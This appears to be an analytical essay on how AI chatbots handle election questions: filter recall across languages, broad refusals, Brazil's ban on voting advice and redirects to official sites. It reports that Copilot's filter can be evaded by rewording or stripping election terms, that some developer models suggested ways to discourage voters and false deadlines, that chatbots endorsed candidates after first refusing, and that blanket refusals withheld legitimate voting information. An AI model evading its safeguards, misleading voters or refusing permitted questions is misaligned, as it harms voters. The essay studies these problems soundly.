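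In *Chatbots*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues then tested the new filters. They wrote 50 questions about the European election and 50 about the US presidential election, translated them into nine other languages and put each version to Copilot twice. Copilot blocked about half. The team also entered a smaller set of 100 questions into Gemini and ChatGPT by hand. ChatGPT had no election filter, while Gemini blocked 98 of the questions. The other two were German requests for a list of the latest election news, and Gemini replied with links to YouTube Music. Both began with the word "Listen", meaning "list", so Gemini may have read it as English.

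All the questions were about elections, so these percentages estimate recall but not precision. A filter that blocked every message containing "election" might have scored just as well. Romano and colleagues cite Gemini's robustness in English as proof that companies can solve the problem with enough effort, but their test couldn't show whether Gemini also blocked unrelated questions.

The filters were also missing from the versions of the models that developers use to build apps. The team gave ten campaign-strategy prompts to 11 of these models from Google and OpenAI, and no election filter blocked any of the 110 answers. Five models gave methods for discouraging Dutch voters, and one Google model suggested false claims about registration deadlines.

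No outside group seems to have published a comparable test of the 2026 chatbots across languages. The closest is Anthropic's own test from April 2026, in which Claude searched the web for between 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. This suggests Claude usually recognises when an election question needs current information. Like the 2024 test, it measures recall, not how often Claude reacts to questions unrelated to elections.

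### Where recognition fails

The largest gaps in 2024 were between languages. Copilot blocked 90% of the questions about the European election in English, 80% in Polish and 72% in French, but only 28% in German and between 20% and 30% in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish. The number of speakers can't explain this, since far more people in the EU speak German than Polish. When the questions were about the US election, Copilot blocked 64% of those in Romanian. Euronews reported that Democracy Reporting International, which also tested Copilot in 2024, found no clear pattern to its refusals outside English and Portuguese.

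Outside pressure can improve safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, which tested chatbots on German state elections, says its work led to substantially more reliable Copilot safeguards in German. But the gap between languages can also shrink because the English safeguards get weaker. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) put 50 of the European election questions to Copilot again in four languages, three months after the first test. The share of questions its filter caught had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four languages.

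Microsoft may have relaxed the filter on purpose. An outsider who gets an answer can't tell whether the chatbot failed to recognise an election question or recognised it and answered anyway. Developers can help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often their classifiers flag requests and how often the chatbot refuses.

Small changes in wording also affected how often Copilot blocked a question. Romano and colleagues changed only the name of the place or election in their questions. Copilot blocked 98% of the versions with "US presidential" but 84% of those with "US", and 81% of those with "European parliamentary" but 62% of those with "Euro". A filter that depends on particular words is easy to evade. In an earlier test, the team removed election terms from a prompt one by one until the chatbot answered, and anyone planning a deceptive campaign could do the same.

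Local elections are harder to recognise. On Facebook, at most 0.17% of the ads from well-known federal and state-level US political advertisers went unmarked, but the figure rose to 0.96% when Le Pochat and colleagues included smaller and local advertisers. In Brazil's 2020 municipal elections, the figure was 1.57%, even though Facebook could have matched the advertisers' registration numbers to an official list.

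This weakness matters more for chatbots, because people were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests. Such questions may not mention an election. A filter built around presidential candidates would probably miss "Is Measure B good for renters?", which contains neither "vote" nor "ballot". To find these gaps, a tester can ask the same question about a senator, a judge and a local measure, in several languages and without the obvious keywords. The test should also include questions about student council elections and the choice of a pope, to measure how often the classifier flags something it shouldn't.

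## Refusing to answer

Once a chatbot has recognised an election question, the simplest safeguard is to decline to answer it. In 2024 Google and Microsoft tried to stop their chatbots from answering nearly all election questions, including how to vote. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini now answer those questions, but their developers train them to avoid telling users whom to vote for. A chatbot can also decline to judge a contested claim, such as that fraud decided a past election. Voters lose something different in each case, so an argument that justifies refusing to endorse a candidate may not justify withholding a registration deadline.

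### Political ads

Platforms rarely refuse to answer their users, but they have stopped carrying whole categories of election material. Twitter banned political ads in 2019, and Facebook paused them in 2020. Since 2020, Google has withheld some autocomplete suggestions, including ones that could be read as claims for or against a candidate. Withholding a suggestion is much milder than refusing to answer, because people can still type the whole question and get results.

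The best evidence is about ads. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) tested a stricter measure than Facebook's pause on new ads in the last week of the campaign. The researchers recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta showed a random subset of them non-political ads in place of every political ad in their feeds. Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

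Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes, which included political knowledge, hostility between the parties, confidence in the election, turnout and vote choice. For knowledge, the results rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. By comparison, college graduates in the study scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than non-graduates.

One reason is that the ads mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Of the presidential ads that the Facebook comparison group saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

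The ads may still have been worth buying. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out a gain of up to 30 net votes per $1,000, and an earlier study estimated that television ads gained about six. The experiment also covered only volunteers in the last weeks of a polarised, closely followed race. Ads might matter more in a contest between little-known candidates. Meta removed the ads from some people's feeds while the campaigns carried on as usual, whereas a platform-wide ban would lead campaigns to spend the money elsewhere or, as some Facebook pages did, to stop declaring their ads.

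The Facebook experiment suggests that OpenAI's refusal to take political ads will do little harm, and perhaps little good, if the ads would otherwise appear beside answers, as they appear beside posts in a feed. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* raises the more worrying possibility that chatbots could suggest sponsored political content inside their answers. That would be closer to the persuasion experiments, where AI conversations moved opinion by several points, so the case for the ban is stronger than the Facebook result implies.

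The result is much weaker evidence about refusing questions. Participants hadn't asked Facebook for the missing ads and didn't know that the study was about ads, but a voter who asks an AI for a deadline and gets no answer goes without information they wanted.

### What happened to the broad refusals

In 2024 there were good reasons for chatbots to refuse questions about elections. *Don't Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections* (Marinov, 2024) described a test in which Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT made false statements about candidates or invented sources, and gave very different answers in different languages. Refusing was a quick way to stop these problems.

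Refusing to answer also withheld the answers that are easiest to check. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* tested six chatbots with 22 questions about German politics and elections, in German and English. Gemini and Copilot declined the questions about the electoral process. Official websites can settle most such questions, unlike questions about which party has the better policies. The European Commission's guidelines for large online services had emphasised less drastic measures: basing answers on reliable sources, encouraging users to consult those sources, and warning them that an AI system wrote the text.

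Gemini's near-total block did not last. By March 2026, Gemini was discussing and ranking presidential candidates in Brazil. In June, Bernard found that Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, responded to election queries in the US, though the default search page still left out AI content. By the midterms, Google wanted voters to use Gemini as one of their sources of information.

Copilot's filter had already weakened by late 2024. Meta AI changed more abruptly. In March 2026 it systematically blocked election questions in a Brazilian test, and in May it answered with lists and tables of candidates. Meta had replaced the underlying model in April, which may explain the change. If so, a software update unintentionally ended refusals that users might have taken for company policy. Developers should therefore rerun their refusal tests whenever the model changes, even if the policy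 stays the same.

### What a voter loses

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI Security Institute's trials with 2,858 people. The trials are a good guide to what users lose when a chatbot refuses questions about political issues, because they compare using a chatbot with the most obvious alternative, searching the internet.

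In the first trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false claims on four issues. The researchers then had each of them look into two of the issues, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rate all the claims again. The other two issues served as a control.

Research helped people tell true claims from false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26 in the statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by only 0.02. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

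The paper's phrase "the same extent" is a little too strong, because the trial found no sign of a difference between chatbots and search but was not precise enough to rule one out. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The interval extends past that range in both directions, so chatbots could have been about a third less helpful than search or about 50% more helpful.

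American evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two nationally representative samples to use ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help, and asked them about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than Google users.

These results weaken both the case for broad refusals and the most alarmed arguments against them. If chatbots leave people about as well informed as search does, refusing to discuss immigration or crime prevents little misinformation. But a refused user who turns to a search engine loses only a couple of minutes. Users who give up lose more, and the results for Taylor and Richey's group with no outside help come closest to measuring that loss.

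A chatbot that declines to answer questions about ballot measures and refers voters to the official guide, which is often long, may be sending them to a less useful version of the same information. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned voters to use either a traditional digital guide or a chatbot they had built with access to California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot users were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's source, though, so ChatGPT or Gemini might do worse with whatever they find on the web.

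None of these experiments covered polling places or registration deadlines.

### Where refused users go

Nobody seems to have measured what people do after a chatbot declines to answer an election question. Participants in the British trials searched because the researchers told them to, and people outside a study may not bother.

The cost of a refusal depends heavily on this. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give 100 people their registration deadline. Sixty of them find the county website, 20 ask another chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, and 20 give up. Suppose also that having no answer is half as bad as having a wrong one, because some people will register in time anyway. The harm from refusing is then

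(20 × 0.10) + (20 × 0.5) = 12 wrong answers

Refusing is better than answering only if the chatbot would have given more than 12 wrong deadlines. If the refusal included a link, so that only 10 people asked another chatbot and 5 gave up, that threshold would drop to 3.5.

The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why refusal made more sense in 2024 than it does now. A chatbot that invents sources might well get 12 deadlines in 100 wrong. A chatbot that looks up deadlines in an official database should do much better, and refusing would then cause more people to give up than it would protect from a wrong answer.

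If Claude or ChatGPT refuses to give a voting recommendation, users who want one will probably get it from another chatbot. Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that xAI's Grok readily endorses candidates. Refusing may still be right, because each developer is responsible for what its own product writes.

### How good is the advice?

The Dutch data protection authority ran the most systematic test of chatbots as voting advisers before the general election of October 2025. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (from the French company Mistral) 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for advice. It compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online tools that ask voters about 30 political statements and show which parties agree with them most.

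The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots almost never chose some smaller parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, even for profiles that matched those parties' views exactly.

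Each party had the same number of profiles, so a tool that matched people to parties well would have recommended the parties about equally often, even though the two favoured parties were leading in the forecasts. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that the chatbots placed a voter on the left or right and then chose the obvious party on that side. If he is right, correcting a general lean to the left or right wouldn't fix the problem, because the errors ran in both directions and the parties in between were recommended too rarely.

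This mistake is less likely in a two-party race. A chatbot that can tell a Democrat from a Republican will usually recommend the right US Senate candidate to a partisan voter. American primaries and nonpartisan local races are more like the Dutch case because they have many candidates, who often hold similar positions. ChatGPT's incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor are worrying because a chatbot can't recommend a candidate it has left out.

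### Refusals that give way

*Who should I vote for?*, a New York Times story from the 2026 primary season that ran in the Philadelphia Inquirer, includes two clear examples of leaky refusals, in which a chatbot declines at first but answers when the user persists. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a picture of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined, but later in the conversation it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. ChatGPT resisted telling a libertarian-leaning Republican in Atlanta which candidate was the most libertarian, then suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor.

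These are anecdotes, so we can't use them to estimate how often chatbots answer after first refusing. They do show why a test that records only the first reply can make a chatbot look stricter than it is.

A refusal that users can get around by persisting is hard to defend, whether voting advice is unreliable or useful. Persistent users get even unreliable advice, and people who accept the first refusal, perhaps because they are less used to chatbots, miss out on any that is useful. By contrast, Adam Johnson, the West Virginia designer, got most of what he wanted from ChatGPT without an endorsement.

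### Brazil's ban

Brazil has made voting advice from chatbots illegal. In March, the country's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issued *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates and parties, "even if requested by the user". They also may not express opinions or favour anyone "directly or indirectly", and they must draw up compliance plans.

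The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that in April, six months before the presidential election, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was. *Boca de IA* (2026), from the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro, found the same in a more systematic test. Researchers put a set of voters' questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rule applied, and again in May. They used new free accounts and started a fresh conversation for each question.

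| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Two months of the ban seem to have made no clear difference overall. The increase in the average is weak evidence that the ban backfired, because it comes entirely from Meta AI, which had just changed its model. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The May percentages are also based on 11 answers per chatbot, so one answer moves a chatbot's score by nine points.

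The institute also defines ranking strictly. It counts any ranking, whatever the criterion, because there is no settled case law on what the resolution forbids. When the researchers asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude replied that it couldn't give a personal recommendation. It then summarised the polls, beginning with President Lula's five-point lead over Flávio Bolsonaro in one of them, and suggested ways to compare the candidates. Under the institute's reading of the law, a list that puts the leading candidates first is a ranking, though many people would call Claude's reply a successful refusal followed by some useful facts.

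The strict reading has some merit. Candidates with low poll numbers rarely appeared in the chatbots' answers, so even a list that endorses nobody can help those who are ahead. But a chatbot could fix that by naming every candidate in alphabetical order instead of refusing to say who is running. A developer that responded to the ban by blocking all election questions would withhold far more than the court had prohibited.

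### Should a chatbot decline to recommend candidates?

The Dutch authority called on developers to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Van der Burgt told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots already decline to help with improvised weapons, and that the same sort of mechanism should apply to voting advice. He also objected that nobody outside the companies can work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer, whereas StemWijzer and Kieskompas are open about their methods. The authority accepted in its announcement that chatbots can make election information more accessible, and it didn't want them to avoid elections altogether.

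The argument is stronger for a chatbot because it advises many people and its mistakes can all point the same way. A friend who gives bad voting advice affects only a few people, and other people's friends will err in other directions. Based on Pew's figures, about 3% of US adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. If a lean in one popular chatbot caused one in 20 of them to switch from one candidate to the other, 0.15% of votes would switch and the margin would move by 0.3 percentage points. That is too little to matter in most races but enough to decide a very close one.

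One argument against refusing is that voters may not do the research themselves. Yamil Velez, a Columbia political scientist who also worked on the eight-week persuasion experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that few voters will spend hours at the county clerk's office researching their options. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, had 61 candidates for governor to choose from and finished his ballot in under half an hour with Claude's help. Rikki Powers in Baltimore used Claude and spent an hour on his ballot, compared with about 20 hours at the previous election. He checked some of Claude's links before voting.

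Both men felt well informed, but they may not have been. Velez warned that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Chatbots are therefore likely to be least reliable in the small races where voters most want help. Without them, though, voters in those races usually guess, go by party label or leave that part of the ballot blank. Dutch voters who can't use ChatGPT have StemWijzer, but many Americans choosing a judge or a school board member have no similar tool.

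Refusals may also hurt the people who would benefit most from answers. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using his team's chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. They could ask it to explain terms in a voting questionnaire that they might otherwise have answered at random. But Zhu didn't want chatbots to recommend parties; he thought voters should ask about the parties and then decide for themselves.

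This seems the best compromise, and developers have already built versions of it. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and his colleagues launched before Germany's 2025 election, tells users what each party's manifesto says on an issue. If a manifesto doesn't cover the issue, the chatbot says so instead of guessing.

Refusals can also hurt developers politically, because users may read them as bias. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure political bias, and he doubts that this makes sense outside current American arguments about censorship. He is right that a chatbot that declines to endorse anyone treats the parties equally, but the measure is more useful for catching uneven refusals. A chatbot that explains one party's tax plan and declines to explain the other's is biased even if everything it writes is accurate.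 Copilot's old filter, which responded to small changes in wording, could easily have produced such differences by accident.

### Contested claims

People often call two different kinds of question "contested". One is a dispute about values, such as whether the voting age should be 16, and a chatbot can set out both sides without choosing one. The other is a question of fact, such as whether thousands of dead people voted in a particular state, and it doesn't become a matter of opinion because politicians keep repeating a false answer.

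Checking claims is one of the more useful things a chatbot can do, and refusing factual questions prevents it. Most Americans who asked chatbots about the 2026 election wanted to check something they had heard. A refusal leaves the rumour unchecked, and some people may conclude that it is too sensitive to discuss.

The obvious danger is that the chatbot will agree with the user instead of correcting them. Luettgau and colleagues tested this in their second trial, with 1,711 people, by instructing GPT-4o either to support what the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how well people told true claims from false ones. This is reassuring but rather surprising, given how far deliberate persuasion moved opinions in other experiments. The sessions were short and the claims concerned policy issues, so I would not assume the same result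 for someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot to confirm that an election was stolen.

A temporary refusal makes sense when the facts don't exist yet. On election night, a chatbot can't determine who has won an uncalled race, so it should decline to name a winner even if one candidate has declared victory.

### Which questions to refuse

A developer can decide by asking whether a reliable answer exists and what the voter will do without it.

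| Question | What the chatbot should do | When to decline |
|---|---|---|
| How, when and where do I vote? | Answer from current official data, with a link | It has no current data for that place |
| Who is running, and what do they propose? | List every candidate in a neutral order and give sources | It can't find a complete list |
| Which candidates share my views? | Compare them issue by issue and point out gaps | It knows too little about some of them for a fair comparison |
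| Whom should I vote for? | Offer a comparison instead | Always, including later in the conversation |
| Is this claim about the election true? | Answer with the evidence and say how strong it is | The facts are not in yet |
| Which side is right about this policy? | Explain the main positions | The user wants it to choose a side |

When a chatbot declines to answer one of the first two questions, it should say what information it lacks and link to the election office, because the voters who ask those questions have the most to lose if they give up.

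The third question is the hardest, because a comparison can amount to a recommendation if one candidate matches the user on every issue. Where voters have a tested tool such as StemWijzer, a chatbot should refer them to it and help them understand its statements. In an American judicial race without one, a comparison that shows where information is missing is better than a refusal. In Brazil, a developer would need legal advice before offering even a comparison, because ordering candidates by how well they match the user could count as ranking them.

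## Sending voters to official sources

A chatbot can link to the election office whether it answers a voter's question or declines to, so that the voter can check a deadline or register. Developers give voters official information in several ways, some of which reach far more people than others.

### The forms a redirect can take

A banner is a box outside the chatbot's answer, like the one that links Claude's users to TurboVote. The model doesn't write the banner, so a mistake in the answer can't affect it.

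A link can also appear in the answer itself. In 2024, when people asked ChatGPT where or how to vote, it told them to visit CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members oversee elections in most states.

A chatbot can also put official data in its answer, as ChatGPT did in 2026, so that voters can read the deadline or polling place without leaving the chatbot. The simplest approach is to return only a list of links, as Google's AI search feature did for many election questions in February 2026.

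Developers can combine these forms. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes "hybrid" services that take dates and deadlines from the organization's database and send voters to a trusted page for the next step.

### Facebook's turnout experiment

The best platform evidence comes from *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of about 60 million adult users' feeds. The message encouraged them to vote and linked to a polling place finder. It also had an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and photos of up to six friends who had clicked it. A random group of about 611,000 users saw the same message without the friends' photos, and another 613,000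 saw no message. The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. Without the faces, the message had an estimated effect of 0.00 points. Almost 18% of the people who saw that version still clicked "I Voted", so clicks were a poor measure of its effect on turnout.

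The estimated effect of zero had a standard error of 0.28 points, so the true effect could have been anything up to about half a point in either direction. That range includes the effect of the message with faces.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with faces produced 340,000 extra votes, 280,000 of them from close friends of the people who saw it. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) replicated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and found similar results. A banner with friends' names, combined with stories in the feed about friends who had voted, raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. The estimated effect of the banner alone was 0.12 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

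A chatbot's banner doesn't show users their friends, so it most resembles the version of Facebook's message that had no measurable effect. A developer shouldn't expect a banner to raise turnout. But Facebook showed its message to everyone who logged in, including people who had already voted and people who didn't intend to vote. Someone who asks Claude how to register is already interested and needs information. The Facebook experiments provide very little evidence about whether a link helps that person.

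### Visits are not effects

Facebook's 2020 voting information hub was more like a chatbot redirect. Gleit (2020), in *Launching Our US 2020 Voting Information Center*, announced it as part of a campaign to help 4 million people register to vote. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Facebook's chief executive told a Senate committee after the election that the company had beaten that target, helping an estimated 4.5 million people register and about 100,000 sign up as poll workers (Zuckerberg, 2020).

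Facebook based its figure of 4.5 million registrations on "conversion rates" from a few states it had partnered with. A conversion rate is normally the share of people who complete an action after following a link. The partner states may not have been typical. They may have had easier online registration, for example. The larger problem is that many people who register through a link would have registered anyway. If that were true of nine in ten of them, Facebook would have caused only 450,000 registrations. The company could have measured this by withholding the link from a random group, as it did in 2010, and comparing registration records.

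The count of 140 million visitors to the hub is even weaker evidence, because many may already have been registered. Democracy Works' *What We Learned About Voter Participation in 2025* (2026) reports that people who actively used TurboVote voted at a higher rate than those who did not, but this is probably another selection effect, because people who check their registration are usually planning to vote.

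AI developers have published even less. OpenAI (2024) reported that about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the 2024 US election. That figure doesn't measure how many people visited the site or voted because of it.

### Redirects in 2024

Some of the promised redirects didn't appear at first. In early 2024 the news organisation Proof News asked four chatbots six voting questions that it had already shown to the companies. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, ChatGPT never mentioned CanIVote.org, even in reply to "Where do I vote?", and Claude never mentioned TurboVote. Anthropic said bugs had delayed the launch of its TurboVote redirect. Meta AI linked to a federal government page every time, and Gemini consistently suggested a Google search.

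Six questions revealed that two announced features weren't working, though six are too few to estimate a failure rate. One of Claude's answers also contained a link to a Nevada voting website that doesn't exist. A developer can prevent this by inserting links from a fixed list instead of letting the model write them.

Grok began directing voters to official sources only after election officials complained. Within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the race on 21 July 2024, Grok was telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, although all nine still allowed changes to the presidential candidates on the ballot. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but others shared its answer in posts that reached millions of people. Grok repeated the claim until 31 July.

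On 5 August 2024, five secretaries of state wrote to Elon Musk, asking him to direct Grok's users to CanIVote.org and giving ChatGPT as the example to follow (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, letter, 2024). On 21 August, the company that runs X told them it had changed Grok to instead send people who used election-related terms to Vote.gov, a federal government site (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the notice directing users to Vote.gov appeared before Grok's answer.

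The officials welcomed the change, which was an improvement for people who wanted to register. It would have done less to address the error that prompted the letter. Vote.gov is for voters, so someone wondering whether a party could still replace its candidate would probably not have found the answer there. A notice in Grok also doesn't help people who see only a screenshot of the answer on another site. The false statement itself still needed to be corrected, which took ten days.

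### How often ChatGPT and Google link to state sites

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) is the most detailed test of redirects. The nonprofit put voters' questions to the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results.

In September and October 2025, researchers collected 497 answers about six states. They asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were. Factual errors appeared in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 answers, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan or Pennsylvania, and added questions about polling places, voting by mail, candidates and how officials count votes. They found no errors in these answers.

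The improvement is probably real, but the true error rate may be above 0%. The second round used different questions and fewer states. At least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists of links, which make no factual claims. Even if the other 323 all contained claims to check, a true error rate of up to about 1% could have produced no errors in the sample. States United also counted a list with missing candidates as incomplete, not wrong. Other audits in 2026 used different questions and found many more errors. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) cites one in which major models got 31% of questions about election procedures or redistricting wrong.

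The researchers cared most about whether the answers sent voters to their state's election website. ChatGPT mentioned one in 39.4% of its answers and Google's written summaries in 55.6%, but the rate depended heavily on the question:

| Service and question | Mentioned a state election site | Linked directly to one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, nearest polling place | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| ChatGPT, all other questions | 33.6% | 31.5% |
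| Google summaries, nearest polling place | 100% | 66.7% |
| Google summaries, all other questions | 50% | 26.4% |

The polling place figures are high because a voter's polling place depends on their address. The researchers' question didn't include one, so the services could do little but refer people to the state's lookup tool. When the services could write a plausible answer themselves, they usually did so without a direct link.

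This is a poor way to decide which answers get links, because a plausible answer may be incomplete. In this study, ChatGPT gave incomplete candidate lists 88.9% of the time for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Google's summaries left out candidates in about 43% to 44% of cases for each office. Arizona was the hardest state, and every written answer about its race for governor was incomplete. At least nine candidates had declared, and filings were still open. Answers about candidates almost never linked to a state election site, where voters could have found the official list.

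### Google's change to bare links

Around 2 February, in the middle of the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words, and the new answers had nine words of text. Later in February, summaries reappeared on a few days. Spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries, so the change seems to have targeted elections.

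States United reports that mentions of state election sites then fell to 0%. This overstates what voters lost, because the researchers looked for a recommendation in the written text, and the new answers had no text. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, including 1.6 to state government sites. A voter could still reach an official page but had to work out which link to trust.

The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed. Its answer included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search more profitable, and States United treats this as evidence of a commercial motive. I give the answer almost no weight, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a company's decision without having any information about it.

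The researchers had also planned to test whether a Google account with a history of visiting election-sceptic sites got different answers. All 79 answers from that account came after the format changed, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the account from the effect of the format.

### Official data in the answer

Both companies changed their approach again before the midterms by adding Democracy Works data to their AI answers. The States United figures therefore describe ChatGPT and Google as they were several months before most people voted. A model that can look up a polling place no longer has to send the voter elsewhere to find it. The data also cover ID requirements. When it announced its partnership with OpenAI, Democracy Works (2026) promised to pass on late changes, such as a polling place moved by an emergency on Election Day.

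Candidate lists may not have improved as much. Democracy Works' data includes ballot information, but when OpenAI described the finished integration in October, it mentioned registration, deadlines, voting locations and "other election requirements", not candidates.

Some experimental evidence suggests that giving a model good election data helps voters. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used an AI guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and others used whatever source they preferred. The guide's users reported a greater intention to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. Intentions are a weaker measure than the voting records in the Facebook experiments, because people often say they will vote and then don't.

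### How many people follow a link?

Nobody seems to have published click rates for voting links in chatbots. The nearest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The gap between 8% and 15% may partly reflect the kinds of searches that produce summaries, such as longer questions.

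We can combine the 1% with the States United results in a simple funnel:

visits to a state site per 1,000 questions = 1,000 × share of answers with a direct link × click rate

The following figures are illustrative. The 1% comes from searches on all subjects. Voters with a practical problem may click much more often, so the last column uses a guess of 20%. The banner row assumes that the banner always appears and leads to an official site.

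| Redirect | Answers with a direct link | Visits per 1,000 questions at 1% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, nearest polling place | 82.4% | 8 | 165 |
| ChatGPT, all other questions | 31.5% | 3 | 63 |
| Google summaries, all other questions | 26.4% | 3 | 53 |
| A banner on every answer | 100% | 10 | 200 |

A banner on every answer would triple visits to the official page from ChatGPT's answers to most questions. But even at the generous click rate, 80% of people would read the answer without opening it.

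If people shown a bare list of links click on a result 15% of the time, as they did on search pages without a summary, and spread their clicks evenly over the links, about 25 in 1,000 would reach a state government site. At a 1% click rate, the banner would send only 10 in 1,000. But the 85% who click on nothing in the list would have no answer to read.

Visits matter only if they leave voters better informed, so a more useful comparison is how many wrong answers each measure corrects or prevents. Suppose a chatbot makes errors at ChatGPT's 2025 rate of 8.2%, or 82 per 1,000 questions, that everyone who follows the banner finds the right information, and that people with wrong answers are as likely to follow it as anyone else. The banner would then correct about one of the 82 errors at a 1% click rate and about 16 at a 20% click rate. Including official data in the answer would prevent 41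 if it eliminated only half the errors.

In general, putting data in the answer corrects more errors than a banner if the share of errors it prevents is larger than the share of people who click the banner. Pew's figures show that few people click, so this condition is easy to meet. Democracy Works also argues for putting data in the answer, warning that each extra click loses voters. It has an interest in that conclusion because it supplies the data, but the arithmetic supports it.

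Voters still need a link to the official site, even when the answer includes the data, because some tasks, such as registering online, happen there. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology says the best thing companies can do is connect voters directly to pages like the one where they can register. A link also lets careful users catch mistakes in the data. The best design is therefore to put the fact in the answer with the official link beside it, as ChatGPT now does. The banner is a sensible backup because it still appears if the model fails to look up the data or the company changes the format of its answers.

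### When the source is wrong or missing

All these forms depend on someone keeping the underlying information up to date. States United concedes that state websites vary in quality and sometimes contain errors. Its researchers also checked chatbots' answers against those sites, so if a chatbot had copied an outdated date from a state page, they would have marked it correct.

A data supplier reduces this problem but can't remove it. The US has no single official source for all its elections, according to Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data*, so the organisation's staff gather information from government websites, documents and officials. They may notice that a county's page is out of date and phone the clerk, but any mistake they miss goes into the database and then into chatbots' answers, where it looks more authoritative than it did on the county's page.

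The supplied data cover only elections in communities of more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Without data for a smaller town, a model may use whatever it finds on the web or a rule that applies elsewhere in the state. It would be safer for the model to say it has no official data for that town and give the clerk's contact details.

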